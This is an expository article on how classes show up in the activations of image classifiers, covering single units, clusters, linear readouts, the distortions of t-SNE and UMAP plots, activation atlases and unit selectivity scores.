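# Class Structure in the Activations of Image Classifiers

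## Activations, classes and what it means for a class to be visible

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, called classes. Since 2012, when a network named AlexNet won the main annual competition by a wide margin, most classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another, and training sets those weights from labelled examples. The network represents a picture only as these numbers, which are called the activations of each layer. The final layer gives one number per class, so the classes are easy to see there. It is harder to say whether they are visible in earlier layers, partly because "visible" has several meanings.

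### One image, layer by layer

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used in later work, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the picture; at each position the network multiplies the patch underneath by the weights, adds up the products and sets a negative result to zero. In the notation of Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, the result for filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is $\max(w_k^\top x_{ij}, 0)$, where $x_{ij}$ is the patch and $w_k$ the weights. The grid of results for one filter is a feature map, or channel. ResNet-50 also normalises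 the values and adds the input of each block of layers back to its output, but the product is still a stack of maps. The maps shrink with depth while their number grows:

| Output of | Grid per channel | Channels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Stage 2 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Stage 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
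| Stage 5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Average pooling replaces each of the last 7 × 7 maps with its mean. The resulting 2,048 numbers form the penultimate activation vector, $h$. A linear step then turns $h$ into 1,000 class scores, $Wh + b$, where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one class and $b$ holds one offset per class (notation from Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020, *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*). The classifier predicts the class with the largest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

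In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel. A channel in stage 5 produces 49 numbers per image, so we need a rule for reducing them to one before we can say how strongly the unit responds. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) averages over the grid. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) takes the maximum, which turns a 6 × 6 grid of 256 filters into a vector of 256 numbers. The average is high when much of the picture excites the channel, whereas a single spot is enough to make the maximum high.

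Vision Transformers, a newer family, have no such channels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) covers a version that cuts the picture into 196 patches and keeps 1,024 numbers for each. This version also has a "class token" of the same size, which feeds the final layer. The natural activation vector is the class token at each block, though an average over all the tokens is also possible.

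### A one-hot target, and hidden layers free to differ

For training, each image comes with a one-hot target vector, which has a 1 in the position of the image's class and a 0 everywhere else. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which with this target equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

The hidden layers affect the loss only through the scores. Replacing $h$ by $Ah$ and $W$ by $WA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the scores unchanged, because $WA^{-1}Ah = Wh$. The loss is therefore the same whether the units of $h$ line up with classes or mix them. The choice of $A$ does matter elsewhere. The step that sets negative values to zero works on each unit separately, which gives the axes a special role, and weight decay, which discourages large weights, penalizes some stretchings of the space more than others. One has to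 measure which arrangement training produces. The loss acts even less directly on earlier layers: according to Alain and Bengio, it directly pushes the last layer to become linearly separable, and any separability before that is a by-product.

The layers in the first three rows of the table have 64, 256 and 512 channels. These are fewer than the number of ImageNet classes, so a full one-hot code cannot fit in those layers. Stage 4 and the penultimate layer have enough channels for one.

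A network's design can also determine how classes appear in its activations. In the network of Lin and colleagues, the last convolutional layer has one feature map per class, and the average of each map is fed directly to the softmax as that class's score. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, instead gave each class a codeword spread over several outputs, so the target was not one-hot. Ordinary classifiers lie between these designs, because they have a one-hot target but their design doesn't specify how earlier layers represent the classes.

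### Three claims about a class

A report that a class is visible in a layer may mean that the class has its own unit there. This claim relies on the distinction between local and distributed representations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. Later writers often call local representations "localist", and neuroscientists call the extreme case a grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother.

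For classifiers, Agrawal and colleagues defined a cat unit strictly, as one that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. It must have high recall (most cats activate it) and high precision (most of what activates it is cats). A gallery of top images cannot show that a unit is a cat unit, because a unit whose ten strongest responses are all to cats may still not fire for most cats.

*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* uses a looser version, in which a group of cells can take the place of a single cell, provided that each group corresponds to one distinct property. A code counts as distributed when only the joint activity of several cells determines the category and the patterns for different categories overlap. Inactive units can also carry information, and *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) distinguishes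 units that are "selectively on" for a category from units that are "selectively off" for it.

A different claim is that the class forms a compact cluster, meaning that its images lie close together relative to their distance from other classes. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per unit (2,048 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50), so these distances depend on all the units together rather than on any single one.

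The remaining claim is that a linear readout can recover the class. In the strict form, a flat boundary separates all images of the class from all others. In a looser form, which is enough for the network's own last step, each class gets a linear score and the correct class must score highest. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) defines two sets as linearly separable if their convex hulls (the smallest regions without dents that contain all their points) do not intersect. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure how close a class is to being separable. They keep every image of the target class on one side of the boundary and find the smallest number of images from other classes that must fall on that side. If that number is zero, the class is separable, whatever its shape.

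These claims depend on different amounts of the geometry. Rotating the axes makes every unit a mixture of the old ones, so a class may no longer have its own unit, but distances and clusters stay the same. Stretching the space along one direction may create or dissolve clusters, but flat boundaries remain flat. Wei and colleagues prove that every affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that keeps distinct points distinct also preserves linear separability.

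### Clusters without class units

Suppose a layer has three units, and every image of class A produces the vector (1,1,0), every image of class B (1,0,1), and every image of class C (0,1,1). Any two of these vectors differ by 1 in exactly two places, so they are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The one-hot vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are also $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Each class is a single point in both codes, so the two codes cluster the classes equally well. The first code also allows a linear readout for each class. For A, $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ equals 2 on A and 0 on B and C. Moving the minus sign to $x_2$ gives the readout for B, and moving it to $x_1$ gives the readout for C.

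But no unit fires for only one class. Unit 1 fires for both A and B, so if each class has the same number of images, its recall for A is 100% and its precision is 50%.

However, each unit is off for exactly one class (unit 3, for example, is off only for A), so a unit's silence could count as a marker for that class. Adding a fourth class, D, at (0,0,0) removes these markers. D lies $\sqrt{2}$ from each of the others, every unit is now on for two classes and off for two, and identifying the class takes two units. All four classes remain linearly separable. A one-hot code with three units could represent only three classes, so this is a small example of how distributed codes can represent more classes with the same number of units.

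### Means, spreads and readouts

Claims about clusters need numbers for position and spread. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the activation vector of image $i$ in class $c$, and assume equally many images per class. The class mean is the average vector of the class:

$$\mu_c = \operatorname{Ave}_i\, h_{i,c}$$

The within-class covariance records how images scatter around their own class mean:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$$

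The between-class covariance records how the class means scatter around the overall mean $\mu_G$:

$$\Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

Both are square tables with one row and one column per unit. The diagonal gives the variance of each unit, and the other entries show how pairs of units vary together. The notation comes from Papyan and colleagues, who recall the textbook identity that the two tables add up to the total covariance of all the images. When classes are compact, $\Sigma_W$ is small compared with $\Sigma_B$.

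The nearest-class-mean rule uses only the means. It assigns an image to the class

$$\hat{c}(h) = \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$$

*Anchor-based Nearest Class Mean Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) defines the nearest class mean rule first for raw images and then for the features a network computes from them. The rule is a linear readout, because expanding the squared distance and dropping the term common to all classes gives the score $\mu_c^\top h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, which is linear in $h$.

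A linear probe has more freedom, because it learns its weights from labelled images. Alain and Bengio attach to layer $k$ the classifier

$$f_k(h_k) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

and train only $W_k$ and $b_k$, while the network itself stays frozen. This training problem is convex, so there is no danger of getting stuck in a poor local solution.

### Separable classes that form no compact clusters

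Now suppose a layer has two units and the images belong to two classes. Images of class A have activations $(t,0)$ and images of class B have activations $(t,1)$, with $t$ spread evenly from 0 to 100. The classes form two long parallel lines, a distance of 1 apart, and a flat boundary halfway between them separates them without errors.

By the measures above, though, the difference between the classes is tiny. Their means are (50,0) and (50,1). The variance along $t$ is $100^2/12$, or about 833, all of it within classes, while the difference between the classes contributes a variance of 0.25, about 0.03% of the total. A plot along the axis of greatest variance, the usual first step in visualizing data, would show only $t$, and the two classes would overlap completely.

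Clustering methods that look for compact groups do little better. The common algorithm k-means looks for the grouping with the smallest mean squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. This value is 833 when the images are grouped by class and about 209 when both lines are cut at $t = 50$, so k-means would return a left half and a right half, each with equal parts of A and B. An algorithm that follows dense regions could trace the two lines, but only with enough images. If neighbours along a line are 5 apart, every image's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class.

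Even an algorithm that looks for gaps in density fails if images fill the whole strip between the lines and the class depends on which side of the middle they fall. The density is then uniform, so there is no gap to find. As *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* points out, a linear probe can still divide such data, because it is trained with the labels.

The nearest-class-mean rule classifies every image correctly in the original example. An image of class A at $t = 100$ lies 50 from its own mean and 50.01 from the other, and this small difference is enough to classify it correctly. Perfect accuracy under this rule therefore does not show that the classes form compact clusters. The accuracy is also fragile. If class B is shifted by 20, so that its $t$ runs from 20 to 120, the rule misclassifies about 40% of images, even though the same flat boundary still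 separates the classes perfectly.

As drawn, the second unit alone is also enough to identify the class, since it is 1 for B and 0 for A. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit varies over a range of about 71 within either class, and only the difference between the two units identifies the class.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Recordings of single units provide evidence about whether a class has its own unit, if they cover all classes and not only the images that excite the unit most. Switching a unit off instead tests whether the network's answers depend on it. Even a perfect cat unit may be dispensable because other units carry the same information. If a search finds no class units, activations may still cluster by class, and a readout may still recover the class from them. Superposition, the representation of more features than there are units, is one proposed reason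 why such searches fail.

Evidence for clusters includes the size of $\Sigma_W$ relative to $\Sigma_B$, the distances between images, and the groups that an algorithm finds without labels. Two-dimensional plots are weaker evidence, because they can hide a gap that exists in the full space. When $\Sigma_W$ shrinks towards zero while the class means stay apart, as in neural collapse late in training, the classes also have a linear readout in the looser form, because the nearest-class-mean rule classifies every image correctly and its scores are linear. One flat boundary per class may still not be enough, because if three tight clusters lie in a row, no flat boundary separates the middle one from both its neighbours. A class with a faithful unit of its own is separable even in the strict form, because a threshold on that unit is a flat boundary. A successful linear readout does not prove that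 a class has a compact cluster or a unit of its own.

Linear probes and the nearest-class-mean rule provide evidence about the readout claim. Their results are informative mainly for earlier layers, because the network's last step is itself a linear readout of the penultimate layer, which almost guarantees a good result there. But the number of dimensions is a problem in earlier layers. Without pooling, stage 5 of ResNet-50 gives 100,352 numbers per image. A sample of 90,000 images has fewer points than dimensions, so barring exact coincidences among the points, a flat boundary could fit any labelling of them, including a random one. Alain and Bengio therefore recommend pooling or otherwise reducing the features, and prefer to judge a probe on images it has not seen.

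## Two-dimensional pictures of activations

A common way to look for classes in a layer is to plot each image as a dot coloured by class. The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 gives each image 2,048 coordinates, so a two-dimensional plot discards most of the relations between images. The relations it keeps depend on the method used to make it, and most published plots use principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP.

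### How the methods place the dots

PCA is a linear projection. It subtracts the overall mean $\mu_G$ from every activation vector and finds the direction $v_1$ along which the images vary most. It then finds $v_2$, the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to $v_1$. An image with activation vector $h$ lands at

$$\left(v_1^\top(h-\mu_G),\; v_2^\top(h-\mu_G)\right)$$

A PCA projection can shorten the distance between two images' activations but never lengthen it. A gap between classes in the plot therefore also exists in the layer. An overlap in the plot is weak evidence that the classes overlap there, because they may differ in a direction the plot leaves out. PCA gives the same result on every run, except that the plot may be mirrored, and new images can be added to an existing plot.

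t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008, tries to preserve neighbours instead of distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. The method first turns the distances from image $i$ to all other images into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

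The probability is high for close images and almost zero for distant ones. The scale $\sigma_i$ sets the size of image $i$'s neighbourhood. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours per image, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to match it. This makes $\sigma_i$ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so the plot loses most information about density. The algorithm then makes the table symmetric by setting $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i}+P_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ images.

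The dots on the page, at positions $y_i$, get a similar table, with $Q_{ij}$ proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$. Starting from an initial layout, the algorithm moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

A pair adds a lot to this sum if the images are close neighbours in the layer and their dots are far apart. Pairs that are distant in the layer have a $P_{ij}$ near zero, so each adds little. The procedure stops at a local minimum, and a different random start can lead to a different one.

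UMAP dates from 2018. According to *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), it builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots so that their own neighbour graph resembles the first. A conference poster, *Reviewer #2* (2025), compared t-SNE and UMAP phase by phase and found that the main difference is in how UMAP lays out the dots, not in how it models neighbour relations. Both methods mainly preserve which points are near each other. The standard forms of t-SNE, UMAP and PCA don't use class labels, which are only used to colour the dots.

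### An early plot of convolutional features

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) applied t-SNE to activations from a network based on AlexNet. They used ImageNet's validation images, which the network had not seen in training, and compared the first pooling layer with the third-to-last layer. Broad semantic groups, such as indoor and outdoor images, were clearly visible in the later layer and absent from the early one. The later layer also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, a different image dataset.

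The colours in these plots stood for high-level categories in WordNet, the word hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels, rather than the 1,000 classes. Donahue and colleagues already expected features near the output to be linearly separable by class, and they found 1,000 classes hard to show in one plot. Their plots are therefore evidence about broader groups of classes, which the network was not trained to predict. Donahue and colleagues also plotted two older, hand-designed image descriptors, GIST and LLC, which formed clusters that did not follow the semantic groups.

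### Ten classes followed through two networks

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted many layers of two classifiers. One was a VGG network, a plain stack of 13 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, trained from random weights on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. The other was a ResNet-50 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, whose weights came from earlier training on ImageNet. Every small processing step is numbered as a layer below, so the layer numbers run up to 60 in the VGG network and 177 in the ResNet.

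At each layer, Hoyt and Owen kept the first 50 principal components and ran t-SNE on them, using the same random seed each time. The VGG network's layer 60 has only ten activations, so they used all ten. In the VGG network, the images formed no separate clusters at layers 14 and 18. Groups began to appear by layer 30, with a lot of overlap. Cats and dogs remained joined through layer 56, and all ten classes were clearly separated only at layer 60. The layer 60 plot is weak evidence about hidden layers, because it shows the network's output after the softmax, where training pushes each image towards a one-hot vector.

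Hoyt and Owen also trained a linear probe at each layer. Accuracy on test images rose until layer 30 and improved little after that, even though the plot at layer 30 still showed heavily overlapping groups. The later layers therefore seem to have changed the arrangement of the images more than the amount of class information a linear probe can extract. Part of the overlap between cats and dogs does reflect real errors. The finished network labelled 88 of 1,000 test cats as dogs and 68 of 1,000 test dogs as cats. At layer 60, some of the misclassified cats sat at one end of the dog cluster, and the network had misclassified these with high confidence.

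The Fashion-MNIST plots, which show held-out test images, look different from the start:

| Images | Position in the t-SNE plots |
|---|---|
| Trousers | Well separated by layer 17 |
| Bags | Largely separated by layer 17, but in two clusters up to layer 49; the two touch by about layer 91 and merge by about layers 163 to 173 |
| Sandals | Apart from other footwear by layer 69 |
| Sneakers and ankle boots | Apart from each other by layer 101 |
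| T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats, shirts | Apart only at layer 173 |

Hoyt and Owen attribute the early separation to the ImageNet pretraining. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. The two experiments also differ in architecture and images, and trousers may be easier to tell from other clothing than cats are from dogs.

One of the two bag clusters contains pictures of purses whose handles stand well clear of the bag, and the other contains pictures of clutches or satchels with no strap or a strap close to the bag. Both kinds have the same label, so the training loss does not reward the network for separating them.

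To examine such cases without t-SNE, Hoyt and Owen defined one direction for each class. For class $k$ it is the first principal component of that class's images alone:

$$\theta_k = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\sum_{i}\left(\theta^\top(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)\right)^2$$

The sign of $\theta_k$ was chosen so that the class mean has a larger projection onto it than the overall mean. The vector describes how images vary within the class, not how the class differs from others. Projecting all images onto $\theta_k$ gives one number per image, which can be shown in a histogram or used as one axis of a plot.

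The bag histogram had two peaks by layer 27. In the last block the peaks nearly touched, but the images at the two extremes were still of clearly different kinds, so the merged cluster in the t-SNE plot still kept some of the distinction. In the one-dimensional projection, sandals also had two peaks at intermediate layers, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled ones, although the t-SNE plots had never divided them into two groups.

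In PCA plots and class-specific projections of the later layers, each class formed a long ellipsoid stretching away from a common core, a shape Hoyt and Owen compare to a comet. Neural collapse would instead give tight, round clusters. The clouds of most class pairs were nearly at right angles by the later layers. The class vectors for cars and trucks, which the network often confuses, started out almost parallel and were nearly perpendicular by layer 18. At layer 30 trucks still tended to have positive values along the car vector, but by layer 46 the values were negative, and at layers 46 and 50 the angle between the two clouds exceeded 90 degrees. Hoyt and Owen confirmed this with a projection that does not distort angles.

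They suggest that the network treats classes that are hard to separate almost as opposites. Angles slightly over 90 degrees would not be enough to support this, because neural collapse predicts that ten class means will be about 96 degrees apart when measured from the overall mean (the cosine is $-1/9$). Hoyt and Owen describe some angles in intermediate layers as much greater than 90 degrees, which is harder to explain by neural collapse.

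### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, plotted single positions within images, whereas the plots so far have one dot per image. From InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, they took the activations of all channels at one random position in a layer for each of a million training images. Each resulting vector has one number per channel (512 numbers, for example). They used UMAP to arrange the vectors in two dimensions, laid a grid over the plot and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture by adjusting an image until the layer's activations pointed in roughly the same direction as the average. They also estimated how much each cell's activations raise or lower the score of each class.

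Halfway through the network, in layer mixed4c, the regions of the atlas correspond to parts and materials more than to classes. One region contains the eyes, fur and noses of mammals in general. A region of water supports classes as different as "lakeside", "hippopotamus" and "starfish". Another region shows people, although very few ImageNet classes are about people. In mixed5b, just before the final classification layer, the regions match the classes more closely. For example, sand and water lie apart in mixed4c but appear together in mixed5b, where they support the class "sandbar".

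An intermediate layer can carry information about the class "fireboat" without a fireboat cluster. In mixed4d, the evidence for this class is spread over separate regions for windows, cranes and water, and the window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly. This resembles a distributed code, but the method makes such a result more likely because each vector comes from a single position and covers only part of the picture. An atlas cannot show whether the average-pooled vectors of whole fireboat images would form a cluster in the same layer.

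Carter and colleagues also used an atlas to predict errors. The region supporting "great white shark" included something like the red stitching of a baseball, and pasting a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and about two in five images switched to the intended class. This is stronger evidence than the atlas alone, because it tests the network's behaviour.

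Carter and colleagues list several limits of the method. An atlas contains only what the sampled images contain, and its appearance depends on the UMAP settings and the grid size. Atlases of neighbouring layers have no common orientation, so a feature can change position between them for no meaningful reason. Averaging is also a problem because vectors that share a cell in the plot need not be close together in the layer. Using k-means would avoid this, but they found the resulting pictures less interpretable.

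### CLIP embeddings

Class clusters can also appear in a model that never trained on the class labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, passed a subset of CIFAR-10 through the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a Vision Transformer, and ran t-SNE on the final class-token vectors. Most of the ten classes formed separate clusters, but dogs, cats, horses and deer partly overlapped.

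This makes it unlikely that visible classes always result from training on exactly those classes. But they may not arise from the images alone, since captions often name the object in the picture and so act as loose labels. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues read the overlap among animals as a hint of superposition, but the plot can't support that reading, because similar-looking animals could also lie close together in a layer where every feature has its own unit.

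### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that the early phase of t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. Bergam and colleagues later proved that a plot with clear clusters can also come from data without clear clusters.

Their argument relies on the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves $P_{j|i}$ unchanged. Each exponential is multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The plot therefore stays the same.

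Suppose that images of the same class are at distance 1 from each other and images of different classes are at distance 2. Adding 99 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, gives 100 and 103, so the distances become 10 and about 10.15. The classes were clearly separated and are now barely distinguishable by distance, but t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both datasets.

The silhouette score is one measure of the change. For each image, let $a$ be the average distance to the other images of its class and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other class. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all images. It approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters and is near 0 when the clusters are barely separated. In the example it falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a positive score, there is another with the same set of t-SNE outputs and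 a score arbitrarily close to zero. They built such an "impostor" for a real set of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, though in different positions.

The impostor keeps the order of all distances, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. The clusters in its plot exaggerate real structure in the data. This exaggeration can be useful. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two groups of points with random noise in up to 4,000 dimensions, the noise made all distances nearly equal, yet t-SNE still showed the two groups. A clean t-SNE plot of activations is therefore evidence that images tend to have neighbours of their own class, but it doesn't show how much closer those neighbours are than images of other classes.

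When the distances between points are nearly equal, however, very small differences can determine the whole picture. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points whose pairwise distances were all equal, changed the distances by tiny amounts, and obtained very different plots. They also prove that, for every layout t-SNE can converge to, there is a dataset with nearly equal distances on which it can converge to that layout.

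Plots can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to plot 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and the plot showed two clear clusters. They then added a single point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. UMAP plots changed less with one such point but noticeably with several. PCA kept the two groups apart.

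### Sizes, distances and settings

Because t-SNE adapts its scale to each point, the size of a cluster in the plot is a poor measure of how much the images of a class vary. The distance between clusters is also unreliable. Once clusters are well apart, the algorithm scores different arrangements about equally, so a plot that places cats next to dogs and far from trucks may not reflect the distances between those classes in the activations. Hoyt and Owen note that the random seed can strongly affect the position of a well-separated cluster, and consider overlap between two clusters a more stable finding. *All the single cells* (2024), a review for biologists, warns that repeated runs of UMAP also produce different plots and that the distances between groups have no meaning.

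Jeon, Park and colleagues examined how often researchers ignore such limits. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separability of classes. Researchers who plot a classifier's activations usually want to judge separability. According to the review, t-SNE and UMAP can indicate whether classes mix but tend to exaggerate the distance between them, so PCA is the safer choice for this purpose. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost no papers reported their settings or seeds.

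The literature disagrees about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues recommend t-SNE and UMAP for this task, citing a user study. Bergam and colleagues prove that no t-SNE plot can place one point extremely far from the rest, and in their experiments t-SNE often drew distant points inside existing clusters. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the others, while t-SNE mixed them in. The findings of Bergam and colleagues matter more for activations, because a t-SNE plot may show an image unlike any training class inside a class cluster.

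### Classes that are not clusters

*Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) objects to the common practice of judging a plot by how well it separates the classes, because this assumes that the classes are separate in the data, which the plot is supposed to test. Labels usually come from people and may not match groups in the data. One class may consist of several clusters, as the bags did, and several classes may share one cluster. If the classes overlap in a layer, readers who judge by separation will prefer a method that pulls them apart to one that shows the overlap correctly.

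*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example with six labelled classes. An analysis of neighbour links before plotting suggested only three groups, one of three classes, one of two and one of a single class. The plot then showed the classes mixed in much the same way. Someone who expected six separate clusters might have blamed the plot's settings and adjusted them until six appeared.

### Checks on a plot

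Plotting held-out images is the simplest safeguard, because a network can separate its training images by fitting them individually. Hoyt and Owen saw this in the later VGG layers, where the tails of the class clouds overlapped for test images but not for training images. With PCA, one can compute the axes from training images and project test images onto them. Standard t-SNE cannot add points to a finished plot, so the test images need a separate run.

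Running t-SNE or UMAP with several seeds and perplexities shows which groups persist. Using one seed for all layers, as Hoyt and Owen did, makes the layers easier to compare but does not test how much the result depends on the seed.

Shuffling the class labels gives a baseline for any score of how well classes match clusters. The dots stay in place and only their colours change, so repeated shuffling shows how high the score can get by chance. This doesn't test whether the picture exaggerates the separation between classes, because the real and shuffled labels share the same distorted layout. Testing that requires computing the score from the full activation vectors.

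The choice of score also matters. In the example with added squared distances, the silhouette score fell almost to zero although every image kept its nearest neighbours. High dimension has a similar effect, so a layer of 2,048 units can have class structure despite a low silhouette score. For this reason, Jeon, Kuo and colleagues avoid the silhouette score when they compare a plot with the original space. They compute a more suitable score for each pair of classes in both spaces and take the difference. Their measure Label-Continuity falls when classes look more separate in the plot than they are in the data, and Label-Trustworthiness falls when they look more mixed.

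They tested the measures on six balls of points in 100 dimensions, gradually pushing the balls together while the plot still showed six separate discs. Scores computed from the plot alone could not change. Label-Continuity fell, but how soon depended on the underlying score. A version based on the nearest-class-mean rule fell only just before the balls coincided, because this rule does not need compact clusters. A version that compares the spread within classes with the distance between their means fell earlier.

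## Recording and switching off single units

To test whether a class has a unit of its own, researchers either record how one unit responds to images of every class or switch the unit off and count the errors that follow. A plot of a whole layer cannot show this because it combines all the units. The main experiments date from 2014 to 2023 and cover convolutional networks.

### Class-like units in an AlexNet-type network

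Agrawal and colleagues looked for units that meet their strict definition of a class unit, which requires both high precision and high recall. They searched the 256 channels of conv-5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet. Their test images were crops of single objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 broad classes such as "cat", "cow" and "sofa".

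They scored each unit by average precision, after ranking all the crops from the unit's strongest response to its weakest. Precision at each position in the ranking is the share of crops up to that point that belong to the class, and average precision is roughly the mean of these values over the positions where members of the class appear. A unit that ranks every cat above every other object scores 1 for "cat", while a unit that responds at random scores about the share of cats among the crops.

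For most classes, even the five best units lost precision quickly as they picked out a larger share of the class, because they also picked out many other objects. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had units that came close to being class units.

Agrawal and colleagues then measured how many units a linear classifier needs to recognise each class. They trained a classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. For the network as trained on ImageNet, some of the results were:

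| Class | Units for 50% of full performance | Units for 90% of full performance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

A single unit reaches 50% for "person", but even this class needs 15 units to reach 90%, and most classes need 30 or more. These numbers are upper limits because the tests skipped many set sizes (such as those between 80 and 100) and ranking units by weight does not always find the smallest sufficient set. Further training on PASCAL changed most of the numbers only a little, although the number for cows fell from 100 to 50.

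Any two classes shared few of their 50 most useful units, though related classes shared more. Agrawal and colleagues take the low overlap as further evidence of a distributed code. This evidence is weak, because each unit in a distributed code serves several classes, so one would expect classes to share units. Listing 50 units per class also forces some overlap, whatever the network has learned. The 20 lists have 1,000 entries for only 256 units, so the average unit appears on about four lists.

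The class-like units also do not correspond to the network's training classes. ImageNet divides cats and dogs into breeds and has very few classes about people, so a "person" unit responds to something that helps with many classes. It is not part of a one-hot code for the training labels, which would need more channels than conv-5 has.

### Selectivity index, precision and informedness

AlexNet's next two layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 units each, enough for one unit per class. Searching layers this large requires a score that a program can compute for every unit, and the common scores can give completely different results for the same unit.

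Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience. For each unit, they average the activation over the images of each class. Let $\mu_{max}$ be the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ the average over all the other classes. Then

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

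For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (activity for one class only).

Other scores treat the unit as a detector that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. For a given class, let $TP$ be the number of its images above the threshold and $FN$ the number below it. Let $FP$ be the number of images from other classes above the threshold and $TN$ the number below it. Then

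$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1$$

The false-alarm rate is the share of other-class images that activate the unit above the threshold, which equals one minus specificity. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires at the same rate for images inside and outside the class.

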